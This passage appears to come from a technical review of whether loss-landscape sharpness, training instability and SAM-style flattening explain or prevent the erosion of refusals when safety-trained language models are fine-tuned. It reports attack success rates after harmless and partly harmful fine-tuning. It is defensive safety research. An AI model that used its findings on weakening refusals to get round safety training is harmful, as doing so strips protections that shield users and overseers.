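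Models also left the edge of stability when trained with smaller batches. With 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, the smallest model was at the edge for most of its training. With 256, it was there only at the first checkpoints, and from step 3,600 onwards no tested learning rate made the simulation unstable. Cai and colleagues lowered the learning rate along with the batch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so even the batch of 256 is much larger than the 128 short examples that Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2.

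The batch size at which the edge of stability appeared differed between datasets. Across five datasets, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size, defined here as the largest batch that still gives nearly the best final loss. The threshold for a fine-tuning dataset could therefore be quite different from the threshold for web text.

This result seems to contradict Andreyev and Beneventano, who found that small-batch training also reaches the edge. But the two teams define the edge differently, and their training differs. An image classifier trains on the same 8,000 pictures many times, which gives its sharpness a long time to rise. Fine-tuning for one or two epochs is closer to pre-training in this respect.

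### The limit at fine-tuning learning rates

Adam's full-batch limit of 38/η applies to preconditioned sharpness. Most published sharpness values for language models are for the raw Hessian, so they can't be compared with it. The measurements by Cai and colleagues can, because they use the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. (They also add the weight decay coefficient of 0.1, which is too small to matter.) In their smallest model, the most negative eigenvalue of −850 was about 9% of the size of the largest positive one, which puts the preconditioned sharpness near 9,400. It compares with the limits as follows:

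| Learning rate | Full-batch limit, 38/η | Possible small-batch limit, 2/η | Limits divided by 9,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 380,000 | 20,000 | 40 and 2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 200 and 11 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 million | 2 million | 4,000 and 210 |

If a fine-tuned model had a similar preconditioned sharpness, a run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would be far below either limit. A run at 10⁻⁴, the rate Max Springer and colleagues used for Qwen, would be a factor of two below the stricter limit. That margin is small because the small-batch limit applies to batch sharpness, which is usually higher than ordinary sharpness.

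The value of 9,400 comes from a model with 43 million weights in the middle of pre-training, and it could be very different for a chat model with billions. If the gradients were ten times smaller and the Hessian were the same, for example, it would be ten times higher. Still, both the table and the learning-rate drops suggest that most full fine-tuning at low rates probably stays below the edge, except possibly in its first steps.

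Those steps are different because fine-tuning usually starts with a fresh optimizer. At the first step, Adam has only the current gradient to divide by, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the full learning rate, however small that gradient is. Scaling up tiny gradients this much can inflate the preconditioned sharpness. Cai and colleagues had a related problem in pre-training, where the weights for rarely seen tokens could dominate the largest eigenvalues, so they removed those tokens from their measurements. That isn't possible in a fine-tuning run, but raising the learning rate gradually from near zero, called warmup, reduces the risk.

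### Curvature at the start of LoRA

LoRA runs use higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, often 10⁻⁴ or more. Their sharpness can also rise for a reason that doesn't apply to full fine-tuning. LoRA adds a matrix that is the product of two trained matrices, BA, so the model's output is not linear in A and B together, even if it is almost linear in the model's weights. The two-weight catapult model has the same product structure.

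Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, measured the curvature of LoRA and five variants that start from different values of A and B. They computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue for one pair of matrices at a time, on 500 mathematics problems, before the first training step. They took no measurements during training. For two layers of Qwen3-0.6B, the eigenvalues for the query matrix (part of the attention mechanism) were:

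| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 26 | Best learning rate, relative to LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Init[AB] | 8.5 | 0.7 | 1/1.8 |
| MiLoRA | 8.3 | 0.7 | 1/3.2 |
| PiSSA | 53.8 | 2.3 | 1/10 |
| LoRA-GA | 264.7 | 17.9 | 1/18 |
| OLoRA | 297.3 | 12.3 | 1/18 |

Variants with more initial curvature needed lower learning rates, as classical theory predicts, but not in proportion. OLoRA's eigenvalue was about 60 times LoRA's in both layers, while its best learning rate was only 18 times lower. With well-chosen learning rates, all ten methods tested reached nearly the same accuracy.

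The study also shows how high LoRA's learning rate can go before training fails. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on code with a rank of 128 and batches of 16, did best at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and scored zero at 1.1 × 10⁻³. With batches of 128, the best rate was 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, and accuracy fell by nearly two thirds at 1.1 × 10⁻³ and to zero at 2 × 10⁻³. The larger batches allowed higher rates, but their best rate was close to the rate at which training failed. Cao and colleagues, who found weakened refusals in many LoRA runs, used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of eight. Their models and settings were different, but their rate was probably well below the point at which training collapses.

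A run can be at the edge without collapsing, though, so this doesn't settle whether LoRA runs reach it. The eigenvalues in the table don't settle it either, because they describe single matrices without Adam's rescaling and can't be compared with the limit of 38/η. Initial curvature also seems to predict the best learning rate better than the highest usable one. On Llama-2-7B, at a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³ with batches of 128, PiSSA still scored 26.9% on code while LoRA scored 13.1%, even though PiSSA starts with about ten times LoRA's curvature and so should fail first as the learning rate rises. The curvature may change early in training, perhaps through a catapult, but only measurements during the run could show that.

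### What changes under Muon

Developers increasingly use the Muon optimizer for pre-training. Unlike Adam, Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and adjusts the gradient matrix so that its strong and weak directions get steps of about equal size. Adam's limit of 38/η therefore doesn't apply to Muon.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026; a different Chen from those cited earlier) studied Muon in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, using language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, mostly without momentum. On a parabola at the edge of stability, where η = 2/h, gradient descent jumps from x to −x and back, so the loss stays the same and each update exactly reverses the one before. With Muon, in a model with 130 million weights, the average step also left the loss almost unchanged, but successive updates were nearly perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.05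 and −0.03 instead of −1. With momentum, successive updates mostly pointed the same way, with a median cosine of 0.71. A version of sharpness adapted to Muon did approach 2/η, as ordinary sharpness does under gradient descent.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, at a constant learning rate, Muon can't stay a fixed distance below its own loss-balance limit forever. The proof covers an idealized version without momentum and assumes that the gradients don't shrink too quickly. Intuitively, Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so as the gradient gets smaller, the slope lowers the loss by less at each step, while curvature raises it by as much as before. A Muon run can therefore reach this limit without any progressive sharpening. Fine-tuning may be too short for this to happen, especially with a decaying learning rate, and the experiments cover only pre-training.

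Doubling the learning rate in the middle of a run raised the loss at first, but the model ended with a lower validation loss than one trained at the original rate. The temporary instability did no lasting harm to the loss on the training task, but this result doesn't show whether it harms something the model learned earlier.

### Loss spikes in the first steps

If a catapult occurs during fine-tuning, it most likely happens in the first steps. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports what looks like one. The training loss rose sharply within the first few steps, and more so at higher learning rates, then fell below its starting value. Higher rates still gave a lower final loss. Mixing pre-training data into the fine-tuning data made the spike smaller. The researchers suspected that the spike might explain why fine-tuning without pre-training data did worse, but they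 called this idea vague and did not establish what caused the spike.

A spike can have other causes. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a model with 300 billion weights, attributes most pre-training spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. It distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can push test results close to chance. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, describes catapults as one source of spikes alongside others, such as runaway growth in attention scores. A fresh Adam state can also produce an oversized first step that raises the loss without oscillation.

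Identifying a catapult would require showing that sharpness was above the limit before the spike, that the weights oscillated with growing amplitude, and that sharpness was lower afterwards. The spike should also disappear when the learning rate starts below the limit. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) provides part of this evidence for pre-training. Sharpness was high in the earliest steps and then fell steeply, and too short a warmup led to spikes. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) proposes a warmup that triggers catapults to reduce sharpness. But those models were at the beginning of pre-training, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from weights that already have a low loss on most text.

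The absence of a spike doesn't rule out instability either. In the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the weights oscillated for about 200 steps before this was visible in the loss. With small batches, the ordinary noise in the loss could hide a small catapult, particularly if the training log averages the loss over many steps.

The timing of forgetting is compatible with a catapult, but also with ordinary learning. Rofin and colleagues saw most of the loss of general abilities early in fine-tuning, and the internal changes that Cao and colleagues measured also came early. Gradients are usually largest at the start, so ordinary learning would also do most of its damage then.

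No study appears to have tracked refusals through a catapult, or any loss spike, during fine-tuning. Such a study could fine-tune the same safety-trained model twice, once with a warmup and once without, and record the log-odds of refusal at every step. If catapults contribute to the loss of refusals, refusals should drop during the spike in the run without a warmup. They should also have dropped more in that run than in the run with a warmup when the two are compared at equal performance on the new task. The study would also need to compare how far the weights moved in each run, because starting at the full learning rate moves them farther in the first steps even when training is stable.

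## Does measured sharpness predict which models lose their refusals?

Even if fine-tuning stays below the stability limit, sharp models could lose more of their refusals than flat ones. If so, a developer could measure the sharpness of several safety-trained models and fine-tune the flattest. Lower curvature is associated with less general forgetting, at least in small models. No published study appears to have properly tested whether the same holds for refusals, and the closest comparison provides little support for the idea.

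### Three losses, three curvatures

At least three losses matter in a fine-tuning run, and each has its own curvature. Training lowers the loss on the new task, and the sharpness of that loss limits the step size. The pre-training loss measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and its curvature along the fine-tuning update affects how much the model forgets in general. A safety loss would measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests, and its curvature along the same update affects how much of that behaviour the model loses.

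Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. The new task's loss has a curvature of 100 in x and 1 in y. The safety loss has a curvature of 1 in x and 50 in y, and the model starts at its minimum. If fine-tuning moves y by 0.2, the safety loss rises by ½ × 50 × 0.04 = 1. If it moves x by 0.2, the rise is only 0.02. The sharpness of the new task is 100 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which run is dangerous. The sharpness of the safety loss, 50, gives only the largest rise that a step of that size could cause.

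When Lee and colleagues compared LoRA variants, they measured the new task's loss before training began. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature of the pre-training loss along the completed update. They point out that this curvature depends on the fine-tuning run as well as the base model. It can therefore explain forgetting afterwards but can't predict it beforehand. Their estimates of forgetting from this curvature were also less accurate for models pre-trained with AdamW, which were more fragile, than for those pre-trained with SAM.

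*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Max Springer and colleagues, introduces the nearest equivalent for the safety loss, an overlap score that also requires the finished update. To predict which models will lose their refusals, a developer needs a quantity that can be measured before training, or after a step or two.

### Critical sharpness

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is hard to compute for a large model. The usual methods multiply the Hessian by one vector after another, sometimes hundreds of times, and the fast attention code that developers use often can't calculate the second derivatives needed for this. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated eigenvalues for Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, but few researchers have done so for models of the size that people fine-tune.

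Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied a cheaper measure in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They take the update d that the optimizer is about to make and look for the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest rate at which this single step would raise the training loss. Critical sharpness is

λ_c = 2/η_c

On a parabola with curvature h, the loss rises once η exceeds 2/h, so λ_c equals h.

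A line search finds η_c. It starts from a guess and doubles the rate until the trial step raises the loss, or halves it until the step lowers the loss. Once it has one rate that is too low and one that is too high, it repeatedly tests the midpoint and discards the half of the interval that can't contain η_c, until the two ends differ by less than a sixteenth. Each test requires only a forward pass, which computes the loss without derivatives. Since η_c changes slowly, the last result is a good first guess for the next search, which then takes five or six passes.

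Critical sharpness can be much lower than ordinary sharpness. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian of the training loss, the quadratic approximation gives

λ_c ≈ dᵀHd / (g·d)

For plain gradient descent, where d = g, this is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. For example, if a loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradient has components of 1 and 3 in those directions, the average is (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9. A single step then lowers the loss at any learning rate up to about 0.18, although repeated steps diverge above 0.02. A very sharp model can therefore have a low critical sharpness if its gradient points mostly along flat directions.

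Kalra and colleagues compared ordinary and critical sharpness in small image classifiers. With full-batch training, ordinary sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness hardly changed at first and then jumped to 2/η. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. In a language model with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW, critical sharpness followed preconditioned sharpness closely. Both fell while the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant, and rose when it decayed.

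They then measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. It fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising through mid-training, a further 50 billion tokens of selected text. This was the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of practical size.

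The cause of the rise is unclear, because the learning rate fell during both stages while the amount of text grew. It is also unclear whether the model was at the edge of stability. The team used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability limit. They also had to rebuild Adam's running averages over 100 simulated steps, because the published checkpoints lacked them.

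### Choosing a data mixture

The same search can be used with two losses. The relative critical sharpness is two divided by the smallest learning rate at which an update computed for one loss raises the other. A developer who fine-tunes on mathematics can use it to find how large a step can be before the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

Kalra and colleagues used this measure to study a common remedy for forgetting, mixing some pre-training data into the new data. Starting from the pre-trained OLMo-2 7B, they computed updates for mixtures of web text and mathematics without changing the model. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the other losses they tested. It fell as they added web text. When the mixture was almost all web text, the values rose for mathematics and for MMLU, a broad test of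 knowledge and reasoning. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, where the model could take the largest step without raising any of the losses.

To check this, the team trained the model on different mixtures at different constant learning rates, for 1 billion tokens each. A mixture with about 60% web text and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave the best balance between MMLU and the mathematics problems in GSM8K. GSM8K scores were highest with little web text and a learning rate above the critical one, while MMLU scores were highest at learning rates below it.

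The measure came close to the right mixture using a few forward passes at the starting weights. But the agreement between 70% and 60% is weak evidence, because how much mathematics to give up for general knowledge is partly a matter of taste, and the experiment covers only one model and one new subject. The measure also predicts that about 60% web text would be best for the full mid-training data, compared with the 47% that OLMo-2's developers used, but this prediction remains untested. All these results concern general abilities, since the model had had no safety training and nobody measured its refusals.

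### The same measure for refusals

A developer could replace the pre-training loss with a safety loss S, such as the average negative log-probability of a refusal over a set of harmful requests. Let g and H now be the gradient and Hessian of S, and let d be an update from harmless fine-tuning. One step changes the safety loss by about

S(θ − ηd) − S(θ) ≈ −η(g·d) + ½η²dᵀHd

If g·d is positive, the slope of the safety loss favours the update, and a small step makes the model slightly safer. The step becomes harmful once the curvature term outweighs the slope term, at

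η > 2(g·d) / (dᵀHd)

With g·d = 0.02 and dᵀHd = 400, the limit is 0.04/400 = 10⁻⁴. The table shows the two terms in millionths:

| Learning rate | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | −2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | −4.0 | +8.0 | +4.0 |

The relative critical sharpness here is 2/10⁻⁴ = 20,000. If g·d were 0.002 instead, the value would be 200,000 with the same curvature. A high value can therefore mean a sharply curved safety loss or just a weak slope.

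This becomes a serious problem for a model with thorough safety training. At a minimum of the safety loss, g is zero, so the limit is zero too and every step raises the safety loss. The relative critical sharpness is then infinite whether the minimum is sharp or flat, and only the size of the rise distinguishes the two. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a step with dᵀHd = 400 raises the safety loss by 2 millionths, and a step with dᵀHd = 4 raises it by 0.02 millionths. The limit is also zero if g·d is negative, because the update then conflicts with refusing from the start.

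Two forward passes, one with the step and one with the same step in reverse, can separate slope from curvature:

S(θ + ηd) − S(θ − ηd) ≈ 2η(g·d)

S(θ + ηd) + S(θ − ηd) − 2S(θ) ≈ η²dᵀHd

This would also help decide between the data view and the geometric views, because the first line gives the direct conflict between the new data and refusals, and the second gives the effect of curvature.

Changes of a few millionths could be lost to rounding error in a model that runs at low precision. A developer could instead use the total update from a short trial run. If 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ all pointed in the direction d, the curvature term would grow from 2 millionths to ½ × 0.1² × 400 = 2. Real steps change direction, and the quadratic approximation may no longer hold at that distance, so the developer would need to test at several distances.

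It is also unclear how often safety-trained models sit at a minimum. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) estimated the Hessian of a safety loss in two directions, in eight trials with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In three trials, the loss curved upwards in every direction within the plane defined by those two. In the other five, at least one direction had slightly negative curvature, which rules out a proper minimum. Where dᵀHd is negative and the loss slopes downwards along the update, the formula gives no upper limit on the step size.

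The choice of safety loss also matters. The probability of one particular refusal can fall just because the model now words its refusals differently. The log-odds of refusing rather than complying would be better, but the developer would still have to check the prediction against the model's answers.

### One model, two values of sharpness

An older objection applies to using sharpness to predict anything. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a ReLU network has counterparts that compute exactly the same outputs but are arbitrarily sharper.

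The smallest example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is ½(uv − 1)². Wherever uv = 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is u² + v². The sharpness is therefore 2 when u = v = 1, and 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. These two models give the same output for every input, even though the second is about fifty times sharper.

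Modern language models allow similar changes. In Llama-type models, each layer contains two matrices called the up and down projections. Doubling all the weights in the up projection and halving all those in the down projection leaves the output unchanged. But the gradient for the down projection doubles, so its largest Fisher eigenvalue quadruples. Guo and colleagues were measuring a down projection when they found that fine-tuning had made refusals 11.2 times as sharp. Rescaling is an unlikely explanation for their result, because 25 small training steps can't change the scale of a whole matrix more than threefold. It is a greater worry when a developer choosing a starting model compares models with different training histories.

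The objection applies less to fine-tuning than to generalization, which is how well a model does on new examples of the task it learned. Two models with identical outputs generalize equally well but can respond differently to further training. Suppose Adam raises every weight by 0.01. The first small model's output rises from 1 to about 1.02 and the second's to about 1.10, so the second model's loss rises 25 times as much. The sharper copy is more fragile in this case, though less so than its sharpness suggests. Measuring the rise in loss along an actual update avoids the problem because it compares the outputs of two real models.

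Sharpness predicts generalization inconsistently. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) notes that simple definitions of sharpness can be manipulated by rescaling, but that adjusted measures correlate well with generalization. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalized perfectly. Kalra and colleagues review experiments in which flatter solutions sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

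Fewer studies have tested whether sharpness predicts forgetting, but their results are more favourable. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, reported a high correlation between the flatness of the loss and how much a language model forgot, and the results of Watts and colleagues point the same way. Both studies looked at the forgetting of general abilities.

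### A flatter model that still lost its refusals

Supporters of sharpness as a predictor of safety can state their expectation as a formula. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, estimate how far the weights can move before a model becomes unsafe. (This is not the Yang of the AsFT study.) If L is the model's safety loss, τ the highest loss that still counts as safe, and λ the sharpness of the safety loss within the weights that matter for safety, the distance is roughly

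δ ≈ √(2(τ − L)/λ)

With τ − L = 0.5, δ is 0.1 when λ = 100 and rises to 1 when λ falls to 1, so a hundredfold drop in sharpness should let the weights move ten times as far.

To find where the sensitivity lies, Yang and colleagues also ranked neurons by how closely they matched a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers. Disturbing only the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss, far more than disturbing an equal number of random neurons. This supports the idea that a few directions matter most. However, they tested their models on new kinds of prompts and after training on mislabelled data, but not after later fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

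Guo and colleagues provide the only close comparison for that case. They measured a hundredfold flattening in Llama-3.1-8B after further safety training, which by this formula should have let the weights move about ten times as far. Yet fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate by 59.6 percentage points in the flatter model and 69.2 in the original.

This doesn't refute the formula. Guo and colleagues did not report how far the weights moved, and their sharpness measure falls automatically as refusals become more likely. The formula also leaves out the slope of the safety loss, which may cause much of the damage. Still, the measure changed a hundredfold while the outcome barely changed, so it is of little use for choosing a model.

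Their results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the prediction less well, assuming safety training flattened that model too. They did not report whether it did. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the original model answered 63.6% of harmful requests, while the versions with 256 and about 10,000 extra safety examples answered 72.4% and 67.5%.

A different geometric measure has failed as a guide to safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. They tracked the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. To protect refusals, they either included example refusals in the training data or kept the model's output scores on those examples close to their original values.

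On Mistral, the second method preserved the refusal direction better, but the first led to far fewer harmful answers. The first method lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points from the original model's level, while the second lowered it by 5.4. The first also raised the model's refusal rate by 53.4 points on a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The refusal direction isn't a measure of curvature, so this result isn't direct evidence against sharpness, but it shows why researchers have to check any such measure against a model's actual answers.

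### What each study measured

A convincing test would change a model's sharpness on purpose, measure the change, and count refusals after harmless fine-tuning. The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Sharpness or related measure | Behaviour tested | Changed sharpness on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Joshi, Cao and their colleagues | None | Refusals | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Refusals under random noise | Refusals | No |
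| Max Springer and colleagues | Fisher information of safe answers | Harmful answers | No |
| Bach and colleagues | Curvature of the loss on harmful texts | Refusals | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Fisher information of refusals | Refusals | Yes, but in runs where they did not measure it |
| Yang and colleagues | Worst-case rise in safety loss | Safety, but not after harmless fine-tuning | Yes |
| Rofin and colleagues | Change in predictions under noise | General abilities | Indirectly, by choice of checkpoint |
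| Yano and colleagues | Trace of the Hessian | General abilities and truthfulness | Indirectly, by learning rate schedule |
| Watts and colleagues | Curvature of the pre-training loss along the update | General forgetting | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Flatness of the loss | General forgetting | Yes |
| Kalra and colleagues | Critical and relative critical sharpness | Mathematics and general knowledge | No |
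| The Pythia-70M study | Curvature along later updates | Loss on earlier fine-tuning data | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Largest eigenvalue for the new task | New task only | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Stability of training steps | None | No |

Watts and colleagues came closest to such a test for general forgetting. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar design to models that control robots from images and written instructions. It measures the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights can cause, tries to reduce that rise during fine-tuning, and tests whether the robots still follow instructions that the new data didn't cover.

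No study in the table does all of this for refusals. Guo and colleagues did each part, but not in the same runs. They measured sharpness before and after ordinary fine-tuning and counted refusals in those runs. They also counted refusals after fine-tuning with a variant of SAM or with LoRA, but reported no sharpness measurements for that fine-tuning. They attribute the milder damage from SAM and LoRA to lower sharpness near the output, but it could equally come from smaller or differently directed changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues tracked drift along a "danger direction" together with safety during a harmless run. Such drift is so far a better-documented warning sign than sharpness, although that evidence too comes mainly from following individual runs and not from predicting which of many models will fail.

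## Does making a model flatter make its safety training last?

If sharpness causes refusals to weaken during fine-tuning, lowering it should make them last longer. Several groups have tried something close to this with methods derived from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). All of them measured safety, and one also measured how much general ability the models lost. But the methods flatten different losses, and some don't target curvature at all. In most of the tests, the groups also mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, which is harsher than using harmless data alone.

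### The two steps of SAM

SAM, which Watts and colleagues used in pre-training, first moves the weights θ a fixed distance ρ uphill along the gradient g of a loss L:

ε = ρ g/‖g‖

It then applies the gradient at this higher point to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε)

Suppose a loss has two minima, both at zero, with curvatures of 100 and 1. The highest loss within a distance ρ = 0.1 is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 for the sharp minimum and 0.005 for the flat one, so SAM favours the flat one.

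SAM's effect on safety training depends on which loss L it flattens. A developer can flatten the safety loss during safety training, so that later changes to the weights raise it less. This approach follows from the forgetting formula, in which higher curvature of the old loss leads to more forgetting. Flattening the new task's loss during fine-tuning is easier, but it doesn't directly affect that curvature.

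Some methods perturb a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, instead of its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a weight w and passes on e = wx. If the loss has curvature h with respect to e, its curvature with respect to w is hx². Making a model less sensitive to changes in e therefore usually lowers its sharpness, the curvature with respect to w, but not if x grows in the meantime.

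### SAM during harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca with adaptive SAM (ASAM), a variant that adjusts the perturbation to the scale of the weights, and compared it with plain fine-tuning and LoRA. The attack success rates afterwards were:

| Starting model | Plain, 100 examples | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Plain, 5,000 examples | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
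|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, original | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
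| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

With 100 examples, ASAM lowered the rate in all six comparisons, by 8 to 54 points. With 5,000, it still helped in five, but by only 3 to 23 points, and the original Qwen model did slightly worse with ASAM than without it. Guo and colleagues conclude that flattening delays the damage but can't prevent it once enough drift has built up. Their results are slightly better for ASAM than this conclusion suggests, since for two of the three Llama models ASAM helped about as much at 5,000 examples as at 100.

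LoRA is a bigger problem for the sharpness explanation because it protected refusals better than ASAM in every comparison, even though it has no term that rewards flatness. LoRA also preserved general knowledge best. The original Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after plain fine-tuning on 100 examples, to 59.6% with ASAM and to 68.2% with LoRA. These results fit the simpler explanation that ASAM and LoRA change a model less than plain fine-tuning does.

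ASAM also used batches of 10, while plain fine-tuning used batches of 20 at the same learning rate, so ASAM took twice as many steps. The extra steps should have made ASAM's result worse, if anything. But the accompanying scores are for general tests, so they don't show whether the ASAM models learned as much from Alpaca as the plainly fine-tuned ones.

### Flattening one neuron in a hundred

ASAM perturbed the whole model and flattened the loss on Alpaca. Selective geometry control (Yang and colleagues, February 2026) flattens the safety loss and perturbs only the weights that seem to matter most for it. The team ranked neurons by how close they were to the direction that separates safe from unsafe answers, and selected the top 1%. At every fifth training step, they moved only those neurons' weights in the direction that increases the safety loss, computed the gradient there, and used it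 to update the whole model.

The loss function comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one for the same request. On requests similar to the training data, the share of unsafe answers from LLaMA-3-8B was 26.6% after DPO and 2.8% with selective flattening. Most of that gain seems to come from a stronger starting method. The flattened model appears to build on Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, which reached 4.4% without any flattening.

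A separate comparison kept plain DPO and changed only which weights the team perturbed:

| Weights perturbed | Unsafe answers, familiar kinds of request | Unsafe answers, new kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Selected 1% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Flattening the selected weights lowered the share on new kinds of request by 2.5 points and did not change it on familiar ones. The drop on new requests was similar with a second judging model, from 16.9% to 14.1%. The gain is small, but it depends on which weights are flattened, because perturbing a random selection of the same kind of weights had almost no effect.

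Unusually, Yang and colleagues also measured sharpness after each kind of training. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 25.2 for the base model, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after selective flattening. The safer models were flatter, but most of the flattening happened under methods that don't aim for it, so sharpness may fall because a model has become safer, not the other way round. Only the drop from 9.5 to 6.2 can be attributed to selective flattening. In their formula, the distance the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe is proportional to one over the square root of the sharpness, so this drop would let them move about 23% farther.

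The team did not fine-tune the models further, so their experiments did not test that distance. The flattened models held up better than the others when up to 40% of the preference labels in the safety training data were wrong. However, the most robust version also used a separate model to score answers, which the wrong labels had not affected. Selective flattening took 89 minutes to train LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 46 for DPO.

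### Preparing a model before fine-tuning

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, made an early attempt to harden a language model's safety training against later fine-tuning. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's activations on its old safety examples, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. During safety training, Vaccine therefore adds a worst-case perturbation to the activations of every layer:

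e_l = f_l(e_{l−1}) + ε_l

where e_l is the output of layer l, and the perturbations of all layers together have length ρ. The model learns to give safe answers despite them. This is SAM's procedure applied to activations, with the safety loss as L.

To test Vaccine, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They measured the harmful score, which is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judges unsafe. Vaccine lowered this score from 52.6% to 42.8% when 5% of the data was harmful, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% when 20% was. When all the data was harmless, Vaccine lowered the score from 48.6% to 42.4%, but accuracy on the task also fell, from 94.2% to 92.6%. This last drop in harmful score is hard to interpret, because a model with no safety training had an even lower score, 34.2%, after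 the same fine-tuning.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, kept the safety loss but perturbed the weights, as SAM does. They first fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data and recorded which of its safety examples it began to answer harmfully. Many of the same examples failed whatever the new task was. Perturbing the original model's weights also raised the loss more steeply on these vulnerable examples than on the others. So within one model, the refusals that are more easily forgotten are also more sensitive to weight changes.

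Their method, VAA, trains on the vulnerable and the other examples as two separate groups. For each group i it minimizes

(1 − λ)L_i(θ) + λL_i(θ + ε_i)

where ε_i is SAM's perturbation for that group, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. A sampler learns to choose the group on which the model is doing worse. After full fine-tuning on SST2 with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 20.0% with VAA and 32.9% without it. On harmless data the scores were 12.4% and 23.1%, at a cost of about one point of accuracy.

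Flattening appears to account for about half of this, since the score was 26.4% without the two groups. But the choice of examples mattered as much as the perturbation. Training only on the examples that were not vulnerable gave a score of 34.0%, no better than ordinary safety training. VAA's lead of about 13 points was nearly the same after one, three and five epochs of fine-tuning. All these runs used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so they don't show whether the lead would hold at a higher one.

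### Flatness that is really a slope

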